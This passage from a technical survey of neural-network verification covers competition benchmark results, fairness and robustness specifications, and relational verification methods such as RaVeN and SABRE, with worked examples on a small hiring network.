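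Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It had no incorrect results in the main track, while α-β-CROWN, which builds on years of research, had one. Bak already had experience from writing another verifier, nnenum. Still, a developer who needs a solver for an unusual rule may now be able to build one instead of adapting the rule to an existing tool.

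The overall percentages don't show the large differences between benchmarks. The table gives the share of problems that each of the top four tools solved, by either proof or counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | α-β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL (synthetic networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve (control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
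| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 76% |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88% | 89% | 55% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 79% | 60% | 68% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62% | 56% | 35% | 32% |

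Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved 83 per cent of the problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but had little or no success with a drone-control network of 275 parameters. The VGG16 problems allow only small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel. Most units stay either on or off throughout such a small change, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. The drone-control problems cover large parts of the input space, where many more units could be either on or off.

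The tools have improved a lot on ACAS Xu. Reluplex took a total of 4.6 days to check the first property on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including that property on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Another benchmark, based on the hardness proof, encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as networks. Four tools solved all 100 of its problems.

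The percentages for different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the organisers removed easy problems from some of them. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they left out images that basic CROWN could already verify, so a tool would solve a larger share of ordinary images than the table shows.

### Tree ensembles and kernel machines

Fairify's formula can describe models other than neural networks, but the pruning needs to change. A decision tree compares one attribute at a time with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box-shaped region and gives a constant score. A developer can write each leaf as a condition, such as "if income ≤ 30 and debt > 5, then t₁ = 0.7", and add the scores of all the trees. The resulting formula uses only comparisons and addition, so Z3 can decide it exactly.

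A single tree is easy to verify because a program only has to check each leaf for a single-run rule, or each pair of leaves for a relational rule. In an ensemble, the number of leaf combinations multiplies with each added tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰, or 2³⁰⁰, combinations, as many as the on/off states of an ACAS Xu network. There is no general shortcut, because verifying an ensemble can be as hard as solving a 3-SAT problem. Each condition in the problem can be represented by a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so checking whether the total can reach the number of conditions is the same as checking whether all the conditions can hold at once.

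Partitioning the input space works particularly well for trees, because inputs in a given region often cannot reach many of the branches. Deleting those branches corresponds to Fairify's sound pruning. If the partition follows the trees' thresholds, the score is constant within each region.

Kernel machines score an input by adding up its weighted similarities to stored examples. They are easy to verify with a linear kernel, because the score is then linear, but harder with other kernels. A polynomial kernel multiplies unknowns together, and the resulting arithmetic is still decidable but often very slow to solve. The common Gaussian kernel uses an exponential of the squared distance, and Z3 has no complete procedure for exponentials.

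A developer can still bound the score of a Gaussian kernel machine. Over a region, the input's distance to each stored example has a minimum and a maximum, which limit the similarity between them. Multiplying these limits by the example's weight, swapping upper and lower if the weight is negative, and adding the results across examples gives a range for the score. This method is sound but incomplete, and smaller regions give tighter ranges.

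### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Each unit still computes a weighted sum, so it fits Fairify's formula without any change. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, fits too, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The obstacle is size, because an image has too many inputs for Fairify's regions and a large convolutional network can have hundreds of thousands of units.

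Current tools handle many convolutional networks when the permitted changes are small. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in a benchmark of networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Binarised networks, which replace ReLU with a function that jumps between −1 and 1, were much harder to verify. No tool proved any rule about the three traffic-sign networks of this type. α-β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems on these networks and left the rest undecided.

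A transformer does not fit Fairify's formula. Its attention layers compute a score sⱼ for each part of the input by multiplying two sets of values that both depend on the input. They then turn the scores into weights with the softmax function,

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …),

and use these weights to average a third set of values. The formula would need exponentials, division and products of unknowns. α-β-CROWN encloses each of these operations between linear bounds and splits the range of a value when the bounds are too loose, since there is no simple on/off case to split.

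Transformers with ReLU layers are at least as hard to verify as ReLU networks, because setting the attention weights to zero leaves an ordinary ReLU network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe the exact complexity for smooth functions as an open question. Wurm states that, in general, the activation function determines the complexity of questions about a model's inputs.

The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The task was to prove that no change of up to 1/255 in any pixel value alters the label. α-β-CROWN succeeded for 123 of 200 images within 100 seconds per image.

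The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result is doubtful because ACT solved only 24 per cent of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark was unlikely to expose such errors, since its designers had already removed the images with known counterexamples. Even if ACT's result is correct, it covers networks about 100,000 times smaller than a language model with seven billion parameters.

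### Using several GPUs

Large networks can also exhaust a GPU's memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to spread the load over two GPUs. The first divides both the weights and the bound calculations. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, it had to use simple intervals for some layers, which made the bounds much looser. For a network with six layers of 256 units, the bounds were still sound but practically useless, with some moving by more than 700.

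The second method splits only the weights across the GPUs and reassembles each layer when it is used. The bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. The saving disappeared once branch and bound began, because most of the memory then held the adjustable α slopes, which the verifier stores separately for every subproblem. One network had only 1.5 megabytes of weights but needed about 1.5 gigabytes for a batch of subproblems, and a second GPU did not reduce this.

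A more natural use of extra GPUs is to divide the subproblems among them. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for changes to a few pixels, ran parallel workers on four GPUs in its main experiments. This shortens the running time but does little to offset exponential growth in the number of subproblems. If each level of splitting doubles that number, four GPUs can handle at most two extra levels in the same time, and 1,024 GPUs at most ten.

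### A query over the whole input space

The benchmarks most relevant to Fairify are the cersyve problems, with two to six inputs, and the TLL problems, with two, because both cover an entire input space. Several tools solved all of these problems, but Fairify's networks have 13 to 20 inputs, and its formula contains each network twice. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness, which also covers the whole input space and requires two copies of the network, only for small networks.

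Splitting the inputs soon becomes impractical at this size:

| Inputs | Regions after halving each range once | After halving each range twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 67 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |

Splitting on units can be better for the smaller networks. AC9, the census network whose regions would take Fairify about 11 hours, has 12 neurons. Two copies therefore have at most 2²⁴, or about 17 million, on/off combinations over the whole input space. Branch and bound would probably settle many of these combinations in groups, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that α-β-CROWN's underlying library can process hundreds of thousands of subproblems in a single batch.

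A developer who made this switch would have to handle the protected attribute separately, because standard verifiers allow fractional values, such as a race of 1.5. Running one query for each pair of races avoids this. Five races require ten queries, each with only 12 inputs left to vary. Counterexamples could still contain fractional values in the other attributes.

The prospects are less certain for BM4, the largest of Fairify's networks. Two copies have up to 636 units, about twice as many as an ACAS Xu network, and the bank data has 16 attributes, compared with ACAS Xu's five inputs. No benchmark in the competition's main track combines a full 16-dimensional input space with two copies of a network. A developer can get a first estimate of the number of cases by propagating bounds once over the full domain and counting the undecided units in both copies. If there are only 20, at most about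 a million cases remain. If there are several hundred, a proof will depend on how many undecided units each split settles.

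## Rules about a single run

Removing the second copy of the network and the conjuncts that relate the two applicants from Fairify's formula leaves the standard form for a rule about a single run. This form requires the output f(x) to satisfy a condition Q for every input x in a region R.

For the rule that the hiring network accepts every applicant with the top interview score, the complete formula is:

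```
Limits:      x₁ = 5    0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1    0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 5    (whole numbers)
Network:     z₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃
             z₂ = −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃
             (z₁ > 0 and h₁ = z₁) or (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0)
             (z₂ > 0 and h₂ = z₂) or (z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0)
             y = 0.2h₁ − h₂
Violation:   y ≤ 0
```

The answer is UNSAT, because the lowest score is 1.6, for a man with five years of experience. The developer can prove UNSAT from interval bounds, without a solver. Within these limits h₁ is at least 10 and h₂ is at most 1.7, so y is at least 0.2 × 10 − 1.7 = 0.3. The rule also holds for interview scores of 3 and 4. It fails at 2, where a man with four years of experience scores −0.04.

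This query has half as many units as the fairness query, and the developer can divide the input space in any way. The rule is also weaker than the fairness rule, since the hiring network satisfies it while treating men and women differently at lower interview scores.

The developer still has to negate the rule correctly. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format, leaves this step to the user. Suppose an aircraft network with five possible advisories must choose "strong right". A violation means that at least one of the other four advisories does as well or better, so the formula must join the four comparisons with "or". With "and", the solver would look only for inputs where all four do as well or better, and could return UNSAT for a network that breaks the rule. Such mistakes are hard to spot in a long file, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention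 a robustness rule for one image that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

### Rules around a recorded input

For local robustness, the input x₀ comes from a dataset and a researcher chooses the permitted change δ. This rule is so common for images because nobody has to describe what a correct input looks like.

Katz and colleagues tested it at five arbitrary points of one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same for every change up to δ = 0.1, the largest they tried. At the other two, the smallest change that could alter the advisory was between 0.025 and 0.05. The running time depended heavily on the size of the region. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1.

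Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one input, so researchers usually report the share of test inputs with a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α-β-CROWN proved that the classifier still gives the correct label after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value.

Fairify's cuts are useless for images, but its pruning suits such small neighbourhoods.

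Physical limits in power grids use a similar region with a different output condition. Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow, which sets the output of each generator for a given demand. A network can predict the solution quickly, but the prediction may be physically impossible. The ml4acopf benchmark checks four kinds of limit:

- the power flowing into and out of each connection point balances
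- no transmission line carries more than its limit
- every generator stays within its range
- every voltage stays within its range

These limits come from physics and the equipment, so the rule has a clearer justification than a robustness threshold. The region is still a small neighbourhood of one demand profile with a known solution. The benchmark's designers also adjusted the size of the neighbourhood and the permitted violation until a standard attack no longer easily found a counterexample. A proof therefore shows that violations stay below a threshold chosen to make the problem difficult, which may not be the threshold a grid operator needs.

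These networks have 22 to 402 inputs. Halving the range of each of 22 inputs already gives about 4 million regions, so dividing the input space would rarely help. Pruning would work on the part of the network that makes the prediction, which uses only ReLU units.

### Rules from engineers

The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the ACAS Xu rules. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives the first one in its original units. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while this aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so the rule limits how poorly the network can rate "clear of conflict" without requiring the network to choose it. The two angles in the input can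 take any value, so the rule covers every direction of approach.

A violation may come from a fault in the rule instead of the network. The second rule requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst action when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score badly after a turn. A violation of the eighth rule, by contrast, confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

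Dividing the region works well here because there are only five inputs, but using Fairify's single maximum block size for all of them does not. Distances run to tens of thousands of feet, while each angle covers about 6.3 radians. A block size of 10 would divide the distances into many pieces and leave the angles undivided. A developer should set the block size as a fraction of each input's range.

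Collins Aerospace's benchmark for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts includes a different kind of rule. If the sensor readings lie in certain ranges, the predicted life must lie in an expected range. Someone who knows the part can write such an if-then rule without starting from a recorded flight. The benchmark also includes robustness and monotonicity rules, which start from recorded data.

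The input is a series of 400 to 800 readings over time. A box-shaped region lets each reading vary independently, so it includes series in which a sensor jumps from one extreme to the other between readings. A proof for the box still holds for real flights, but a counterexample may be physically impossible. Cutting the box into smaller regions is impractical if hundreds of readings vary. In the robustness rules only 2 to 16 vary, and halving each of 16 ranges gives 65,536 regions. The work of pruning doesn't multiply with the number of inputs.

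### Error limits for database indexes

A learned index is a network that predicts where a database stores the record for a given key. If the prediction is never off by more than 50 positions, the database can find any record by searching 50 positions on either side of the predicted one. A larger error could make the database miss a record.

Here the stored data determine the rule. Suppose the keys from 1,000 to 1,010 occupy positions 200 to 204. To guarantee an error of at most 50, the network's output must lie between 154 and 250 for every key in that interval. A range of 150 to 254 would be too loose, because the network could then predict 254 for the record at position 200, an error of 54.

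The specification is a list of such pairs of intervals, so it is already partitioned. Because there is only one input, splitting the intervals further takes little computation, and most units will stay on or off within a narrow interval of keys. Fairify's approach therefore fits this rule better than it fits fairness.

The original learned index is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handle this switch poorly, so the benchmark uses one larger network instead. A developer who deploys the tree can't rely on a proof about the larger network.

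### Stability certificates for controllers

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. Control engineers often prove that the machine is stable with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. If V falls at every step, the machine settles into a steady state. This rule comes from control theory, but V is learned through training and, like the controller, is often a neural network.

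Write g(x) for the state one step after x. The solver looks for a state where V fails to fall:

c₁ < V(x) < c₂ and V(g(x)) ≥ V(x).

The limits c₁ and c₂ define a ring-shaped region around the resting point. The ring leaves out the resting point, where V cannot fall any further. Because the ring is not a box, the developer encloses it in one and adds the condition on V(x) to the formula.

This is still a single-run rule, even though the formula contains V twice. The state x determines g(x), so only x varies, and running the combined system once is enough to check any instance. With six inputs, the drone benchmark LSNC-ReLU is small enough to partition, since halving every input range twice gives 4,096 regions.

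Interval bounds alone are a poor way to finish the proof. Suppose V(x) ranges from 4 to 5 over a region and V(g(x)) ranges from 3.9 to 4.9. Even if V falls by 0.1 from every state in the region, the bounds cannot prove it because the two intervals overlap. CROWN or an exact SMT formula can avoid this problem.

The cersyve benchmark checks a related certificate, which marks some states as safe. Every marked state must satisfy the safety constraints and lead to another marked state. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a marked state will always stay in marked states, so checking a single step is enough to guarantee safety over the whole run.

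### Building a rule into the network

Fairify's solver accepts conditions that involve both inputs and outputs. For instance, a developer could require the hiring network's score to be at least a fifth of the interview score by writing the violation as y < 0.2x₁. The rule holds for interview scores of 4 and 5 but fails at 3, where the network gives a man with five years of experience 0.4, below the required 0.6.

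The first version of VNN-LIB couldn't express such a condition, so benchmark designers moved part of the rule into the network. In this example, they would add the output d = y − 0.2x₁ and require d ≥ 0. The last layer needs x₁ to compute d, and a skip connection can carry it past the hidden layers. A plain ReLU network can do the same with an extra hidden unit, because ReLU(x₁) = x₁ when x₁ is positive. If an input can be negative, the developer can add a large enough constant before the ReLU and subtract it afterwards. The extra unit is always on, so it adds no case split.

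The LinearizeNN benchmark uses a skip connection for an aircraft-taxiing controller. Its designers had approximated the controller by a set of simple linear models, each for its own region, and wanted to prove that the approximation was close enough. The rule for each region is

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U,

where Ax + b is the linear model and L and U set the margin. With the inputs available at the output, one more linear layer can compute f(x) − Ax − b, and the verifier only has to check that the result lies between L and U.

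The power-grid benchmark follows the layers that predict the solution with layers that calculate how far the solution violates each physical limit. These calculations involve squares, sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express.

Version 2.0 of the format removes part of the need for such workarounds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) gives the format a formal syntax, a type system and a more expressive query language. According to Ladner and colleagues, it allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification, and every benchmark in the 2026 main track came with a version in the new format. But a property containing a sine is no easier to decide in the new format, and the power-grid rule remains outside the linear arithmetic of Fairify's formula wherever the developer puts the sines.

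CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, automates the workaround. A developer writes a rule in a high-level language, and CAISAR translates the parts that a verifier's format cannot express into extra network operations. The researchers tested it on the ACAS Xu rules. The networks use rescaled numbers, so the first rule's limit of 1,500 corresponds to a raw output of about 3.991. CAISAR added the conversions to the network so that the rules could stay in their original units.

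This made verification much harder for some tools. PyRAT proved six of the ten rules on the original networks but only two with the conversions, and timed out on the rest. nnenum gave the same answers as before on seven rules and crashed on three. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three rules that hold. Alberti and colleagues attribute PyRAT's slowdown to CAISAR splitting the input into single numbers, whereas verifiers are optimised for whole arrays.

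Most of this extra work is avoidable when the rule only converts between units. If the network rescales an input i to (i − m)/r and multiplies it by a weight w, the result is (w/r)i − wm/r. A program can therefore make the conversion by changing the first layer's weights and constants, without adding any operations. It can do the same with the last layer. This method doesn't work for a rule with sines or products of inputs.

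Once part of the rule is in the network, the developer has to trust the added layers as well as the specification. A wrong sign in those layers would produce a valid proof of a different rule. To catch such errors, the developer can calculate the rule separately in ordinary code and compare the results on many random inputs.

Some added layers are approximations learned from data. The taxiing controller takes camera images, so the LinearizeNN benchmark puts an image generator in front of it. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else in the scene. This reduces the input to four numbers, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The drone benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small ReLU network, and its stability proof applies to that approximation.

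### Full operating range or sampled points

The table gives α-β-CROWN's 2026 results for the benchmarks with rules beyond ordinary robustness. The database row also includes networks for other computer systems, and some rows include monotonicity rules.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Where the rules apply | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 2–6 | Full state space, within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
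| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | Rings around the resting point | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Large parts of the input space | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller (LinearizeNN) | 4 | The region of each linear model | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Database indexes and similar (NN4Sys) | 1–308 | Chosen intervals | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Engine life | 400–800 | Set ranges, or near recorded data | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 22–402 | Near known demand profiles | 62 | 6 | 1 |

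Only the cersyve rules cover a full operating range as they stand. Index rules could too if the developer placed the intervals end to end across all possible keys. Each ACAS Xu rule covers a large set of situations, but the ten rules together leave many situations without a requirement. The power-grid rules and local robustness apply only near sampled points.

Sampling more points helps only when the network has few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, each rescaled to a range of about 1, so a neighbourhood with δ = 0.1 covers at most 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, of the input space. Roughly 3,000 such neighbourhoods could cover all of it. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values and changes of up to 1/255, the number needed would have more than 6,000 digits.

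The lender's network has more inputs than ACAS Xu, but each of them also has a meaning, so the lender can write a rule such as "never refuse an applicant with no debt and an income above $200,000" without starting from past applications.

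## Rules that compare two runs

To check a rule that compares two runs, the developer keeps both copies of the network in Fairify's formula and changes only the conditions that relate the two inputs and the condition that relates the two outputs. The table gives four such rules, each written as the violation the solver looks for.

| Rule | Relation between the inputs | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
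| Monotonicity in attribute i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other j | y > 0 and y′ ≤ 0 |
| Global robustness | −εᵢ ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every i | y − y′ > δ or y′ − y > δ |
| Global robustness with confidence | −εᵢ ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every i | conf(x) > κ and M(x) ≠ M(x′) |
| Equivalence of networks f and g | x = x′ | f(x) − g(x′) > δ or g(x′) − f(x) > δ |

Here y and y′ are the two scores, M is the decision, and conf(x) is the probability that the network assigns to its decision on x. The version with confidence comes from Athavale and colleagues. The precautions against separating the members of a pair still apply, except under equivalence, where both networks receive the same input, so any cut is safe.

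### The four rules on the hiring network

An employer would expect more experience never to turn an acceptance into a rejection. The hiring network breaks this rule. The applicant (1, 0, 3) is a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience. The network gives her a score of 0.12 and accepts her. With five years of experience, the same woman scores −0.2 and the network rejects her. Each extra year adds 0.24 to the score through the first hidden unit but subtracts 0.4 through the second once that unit is on.

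Because the inputs are ordered, this rule has only one forbidden case, refusing the more experienced applicant while accepting the other, whereas fairness has two. A stricter version requires that the score never falls as experience increases. The network breaks that version even where the decision stays the same. For example, its output for a woman with an interview score of 1 drops from 0.44 to 0.28 between her first and second years of experience.

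In this example of global robustness, two applicants of the same gender are similar if their interview scores differ by at most one point and their experience by at most one year. A rule that similar applicants always get the same decision would fail at the decision boundary, as ε-fairness does, so the rule in the table instead limits the difference between the network's scores for them to δ. The largest difference is 0.76, between two women, (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2), who score 1.04 and 0.28. The network satisfies the rule with δ = 0.8 but not with δ = 0.7.

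With the confidence condition, the rule can still be about decisions. If κ = 0.7, it covers an accepted applicant only if her score is above ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A similar applicant would be refused only if the score dropped by more than 0.85, and no drop between similar applicants exceeds 0.76. The rule covers no refusals, because a confident refusal needs a score below about −0.85 and the lowest score in the whole domain is −0.8. The rule therefore holds, although the network accepts (1, 0, 3) and refuses (1, 0, 4).

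With more than two classes, confidence usually comes from the softmax function and is not linear in the outputs. If κ is at least ½, a developer can instead use the linear condition that the highest output exceeds every other output by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). Every input with confidence above κ meets this condition, so UNSAT still proves the rule. Some less confident inputs also meet it, so the developer has to check a SAT result by running the network.

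Equivalence is useful when a developer compresses or retrains a network. Suppose the employer stores the weight 0.4 in the second hidden unit as 0.5 to save memory. The unit's sum rises by 0.1 for each year of experience, so its output rises and the score falls, each by at most 0.5. The two networks are equivalent for δ = 0.5, but the woman (1, 0, 3) now scores −0.18 and loses the job. An employer who cares about decisions should use fairness's output condition here too.

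An equivalence query could also check Fairify's heuristic pruning. If the original and pruned networks make the same decision on every input in a region, an UNSAT result for the pruned network also holds for the original. This query has one set of inputs instead of two, but it still includes the full network that the solver couldn't handle, so it may also time out.

### Bounding the difference between two copies

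Bounding each copy separately ignores most of the rule's constraints on the pair. FairQuant's intervals place women's scores between −0.2 and 2.64 and men's between −0.8 and 2.37. Based on these intervals, a woman could score up to 3.44 more than an otherwise identical man, but the true maximum is 0.6. The estimate is so high because it compares a woman with an interview score of 5 to a man with an interview score of 1, while the fairness rule applies only to pairs with the same interview score.

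Merging the copies so that they share the interview score and experience removes part of the error. The limit falls to 1.24 with the same straight lines around each unit, and adjusting the slopes of those lines, as α-β-CROWN does, lowers it to 0.79. The rest of the error remains because the lines enclose the woman's second hidden unit and the man's separately, so the calculation can place hers at the bottom of its range and his at the top, although the two always move together.

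RaVeN, a tool by Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), treats the difference between corresponding units as a separate variable. Fukuda and colleagues describe how RaVeN carries bounds on these differences through the network. For each unit, Δz = z − z′ is the difference between its weighted sums in the two copies, and Δh = h − h′ is the difference between its outputs. The constant terms cancel, so Δz is a weighted sum of the previous layer's Δh values, using the network's usual weights.

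The ReLU step relies on two facts: the function never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. If Δz is positive, Δh lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz is negative, Δh lies between Δz and 0. When Δz can have either sign and ranges from l to u, RaVeN encloses both possibilities between two straight lines:

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

RaVeN also computes limits for each copy, because these sometimes determine the difference exactly. If a unit is off in both copies, Δh is 0, and if it is on in both, Δh equals Δz.

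For a woman and an otherwise identical man, the first layer's differences are Δz₁ = −0.5 and Δz₂ = −0.7. The first unit is always on, so Δh₁ is also −0.5. Δh₂ lies between −0.7 and 0. The difference in scores is 0.2Δh₁ − Δh₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.6. These limits are exact, and the calculation needs no case splits.

A limit on the difference shows where two decisions might differ, but it does not by itself prove that they are equal. Here, a violation is possible only if the woman scores between −0.1 and 0.6. Only seven of the 30 women do, so we know that 23 pairs are fair without checking them further. Six of the remaining seven pairs are violations.

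Monotonicity can be even easier to prove, because the signs of the differences are sometimes enough. If the interview score rises by d, the first hidden unit rises by 2d, and the second stays the same or falls. The output score therefore rises by at least 0.4d, which proves that a better interview never turns a hire into a rejection. For experience, both hidden units can rise, and they have opposite effects on the output score. The limits are then inconclusive, and they could not prove the rule for experience because it is false.

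Difference variables would also have proved fairness for the five credit networks in which PyFair's developers disconnected the age input. Every difference in these networks is 0 from the first layer onwards, so one pass through each network is enough for the proof.

For two networks with different weights, the propagation needs an extra term. If the weights are W and W′, then apart from the difference in constant terms,

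Δz = W·Δh + (W − W′)·h′,

where Δh and h′ refer to the previous layer. Small changes in the weights can therefore produce large differences where the units' values are large, so the limits on the individual copies matter more than they do for fairness.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

RaVeN's lines can be too loose to prove a rule, as in the robustness example with δ = 0.8. Let Δx₁ and Δx₃ be the differences in interview score and experience, each between −1 and 1. Then Δz₂ = −0.2Δx₁ + 0.4Δx₃ ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, and the lower line gives Δh₂ ≥ 0.5Δz₂ − 0.3. The difference in scores is at most

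0.5Δx₁ + 0.04Δx₃ + 0.3 ≤ 0.84,

which is slightly too high for a proof. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues introduced in 2026, splits such a problem according to the sign of Δz₂:

| Case | Limit on Δh₂ | Limit on the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Δz₂ ≥ 0 | Δh₂ ≥ 0 | 0.4Δx₁ + 0.24Δx₃ ≤ 0.64 |
| Δz₂ ≤ 0 | Δh₂ ≥ Δz₂ | 0.6Δx₁ − 0.16Δx₃ ≤ 0.76 |

Both limits are below 0.8, and swapping the two applicants gives the same result in the other direction, so the rule holds. Ordinary branch and bound would split on whether the unit is on for one applicant. If it is on, the limit would still be 0.84 because the other applicant's unit could be on or off, so the verifier would have to split on that unit too. In a small example by Fukuda and colleagues, splitting on a single unit put the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a difference put it between −0.067 and 0.15.

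For each subproblem, SABRE solves linear programs to find the lowest and highest difference in outputs. The programs include the limits on the inputs, the equations for both copies of the network and for their differences, the linear bounds on the ReLU units, and the signs fixed by earlier splits. If the difference stays within δ, SABRE has proved the subproblem. If the difference could exceed δ but the pair of inputs the program returns is a false alarm, SABRE splits the subproblem on another difference.

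The choice of which difference to split matters, but testing every candidate would take too long. SABRE estimates the benefit of each split from the linear program's dual, a companion problem whose value is a safe bound on the original. That bound is a sum with separate terms for each unit, so calculating how much a split would change it takes little computation.

### What SABRE solved

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. Three of the alternatives also use branch and bound. ClasIS and DualIS both split on single units, but ClasIS chooses them as ordinary verifiers do, while DualIS uses an estimate like SABRE's. RandRS splits on randomly chosen differences. All of them run RaVeN first, so the table counts only the additional problems each one solved.

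| Benchmark | Units | Problems | RaVeN | ClasIS | DualIS | RandRS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | +12 | +9 | +44 | +67 |
| MNIST-F (digits) | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | +23 | +27 | +44 | +54 |
| MNIST-C (digits) | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | +6 | +8 | +11 | +27 |
| CIFAR (objects) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | +28 | +31 | +8 | +23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | +24 | +23 | +9 | +33 |
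| Total | | 817 | 115 | +93 | +98 | +116 | +204 |

Fukuda and colleagues used ClasIS in place of RABBit, an earlier tool by Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) that also splits on single units. They could not run RABBit on their problems because it checks a different relational rule, which is about whether a single small change can make a network misclassify many inputs. The results do not show how RABBit would perform if its developers adapted it.

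SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39 per cent. On ACAS Xu, they solved 109 of 230 with seven minutes for each problem. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved every single-run ACAS Xu problem in less time. The comparison is rough because the rules differ, but it suggests that relational verification is still well behind single-run verification.

"Global" also covers a different range of inputs depending on the network. For ACAS Xu, the two inputs can lie anywhere in the original benchmark's operating ranges. For the image networks, both must lie close to one chosen image, with a maximum difference per pixel of between 2/256 and 12/256. A proof therefore covers all the similar pairs in that small neighbourhood but doesn't cover images outside it.

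CIFAR is the exception to SABRE's lead, and the results depend on how far apart the two inputs may be:

| Largest difference per pixel | ClasIS | DualIS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

RaVeN's lines explain part of this pattern. If Δz ranges from −r to r, the lines are at most r/2 away from the true limits, so a split on Δz can remove no more than that. When the inputs are very close together, r is small and a split gains little. Fukuda and colleagues also point out that the CIFAR network has many more undecided units than the other image networks of similar structure, so each split on a difference improves only a small part of the result.

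SABRE is sound but incomplete, because the network can still be nonlinear after the sign of every difference is fixed. Fixing every unit as on or off would make it linear. If Δz is 0.7, for example, Δh can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, depending on whether the unit is on in each copy. SABRE can therefore run out of differences to split before it has ruled out every false alarm.

This limitation matters particularly for fairness because, under Definition 1, an otherwise identical woman and man always differ by the same amount in each first-layer sum. The sign of that difference is known from the start, so SABRE has nothing to split in that layer, or anywhere in a network with only one hidden layer. A developer who wants to verify fairness with difference variables should also allow splits on single units. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of split as future work.

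### Two networks in one specification file

Until recently, a developer with a relational rule had to merge the two copies of the network by hand before most verifiers would accept the query. This is why Biswas and Rajan could not state their fairness rule in DNNV. Daggitt and his coauthors point out that merging prevents the solver from sharing bounds between the copies and means that the solver checks a different file from the one the developer deploys.

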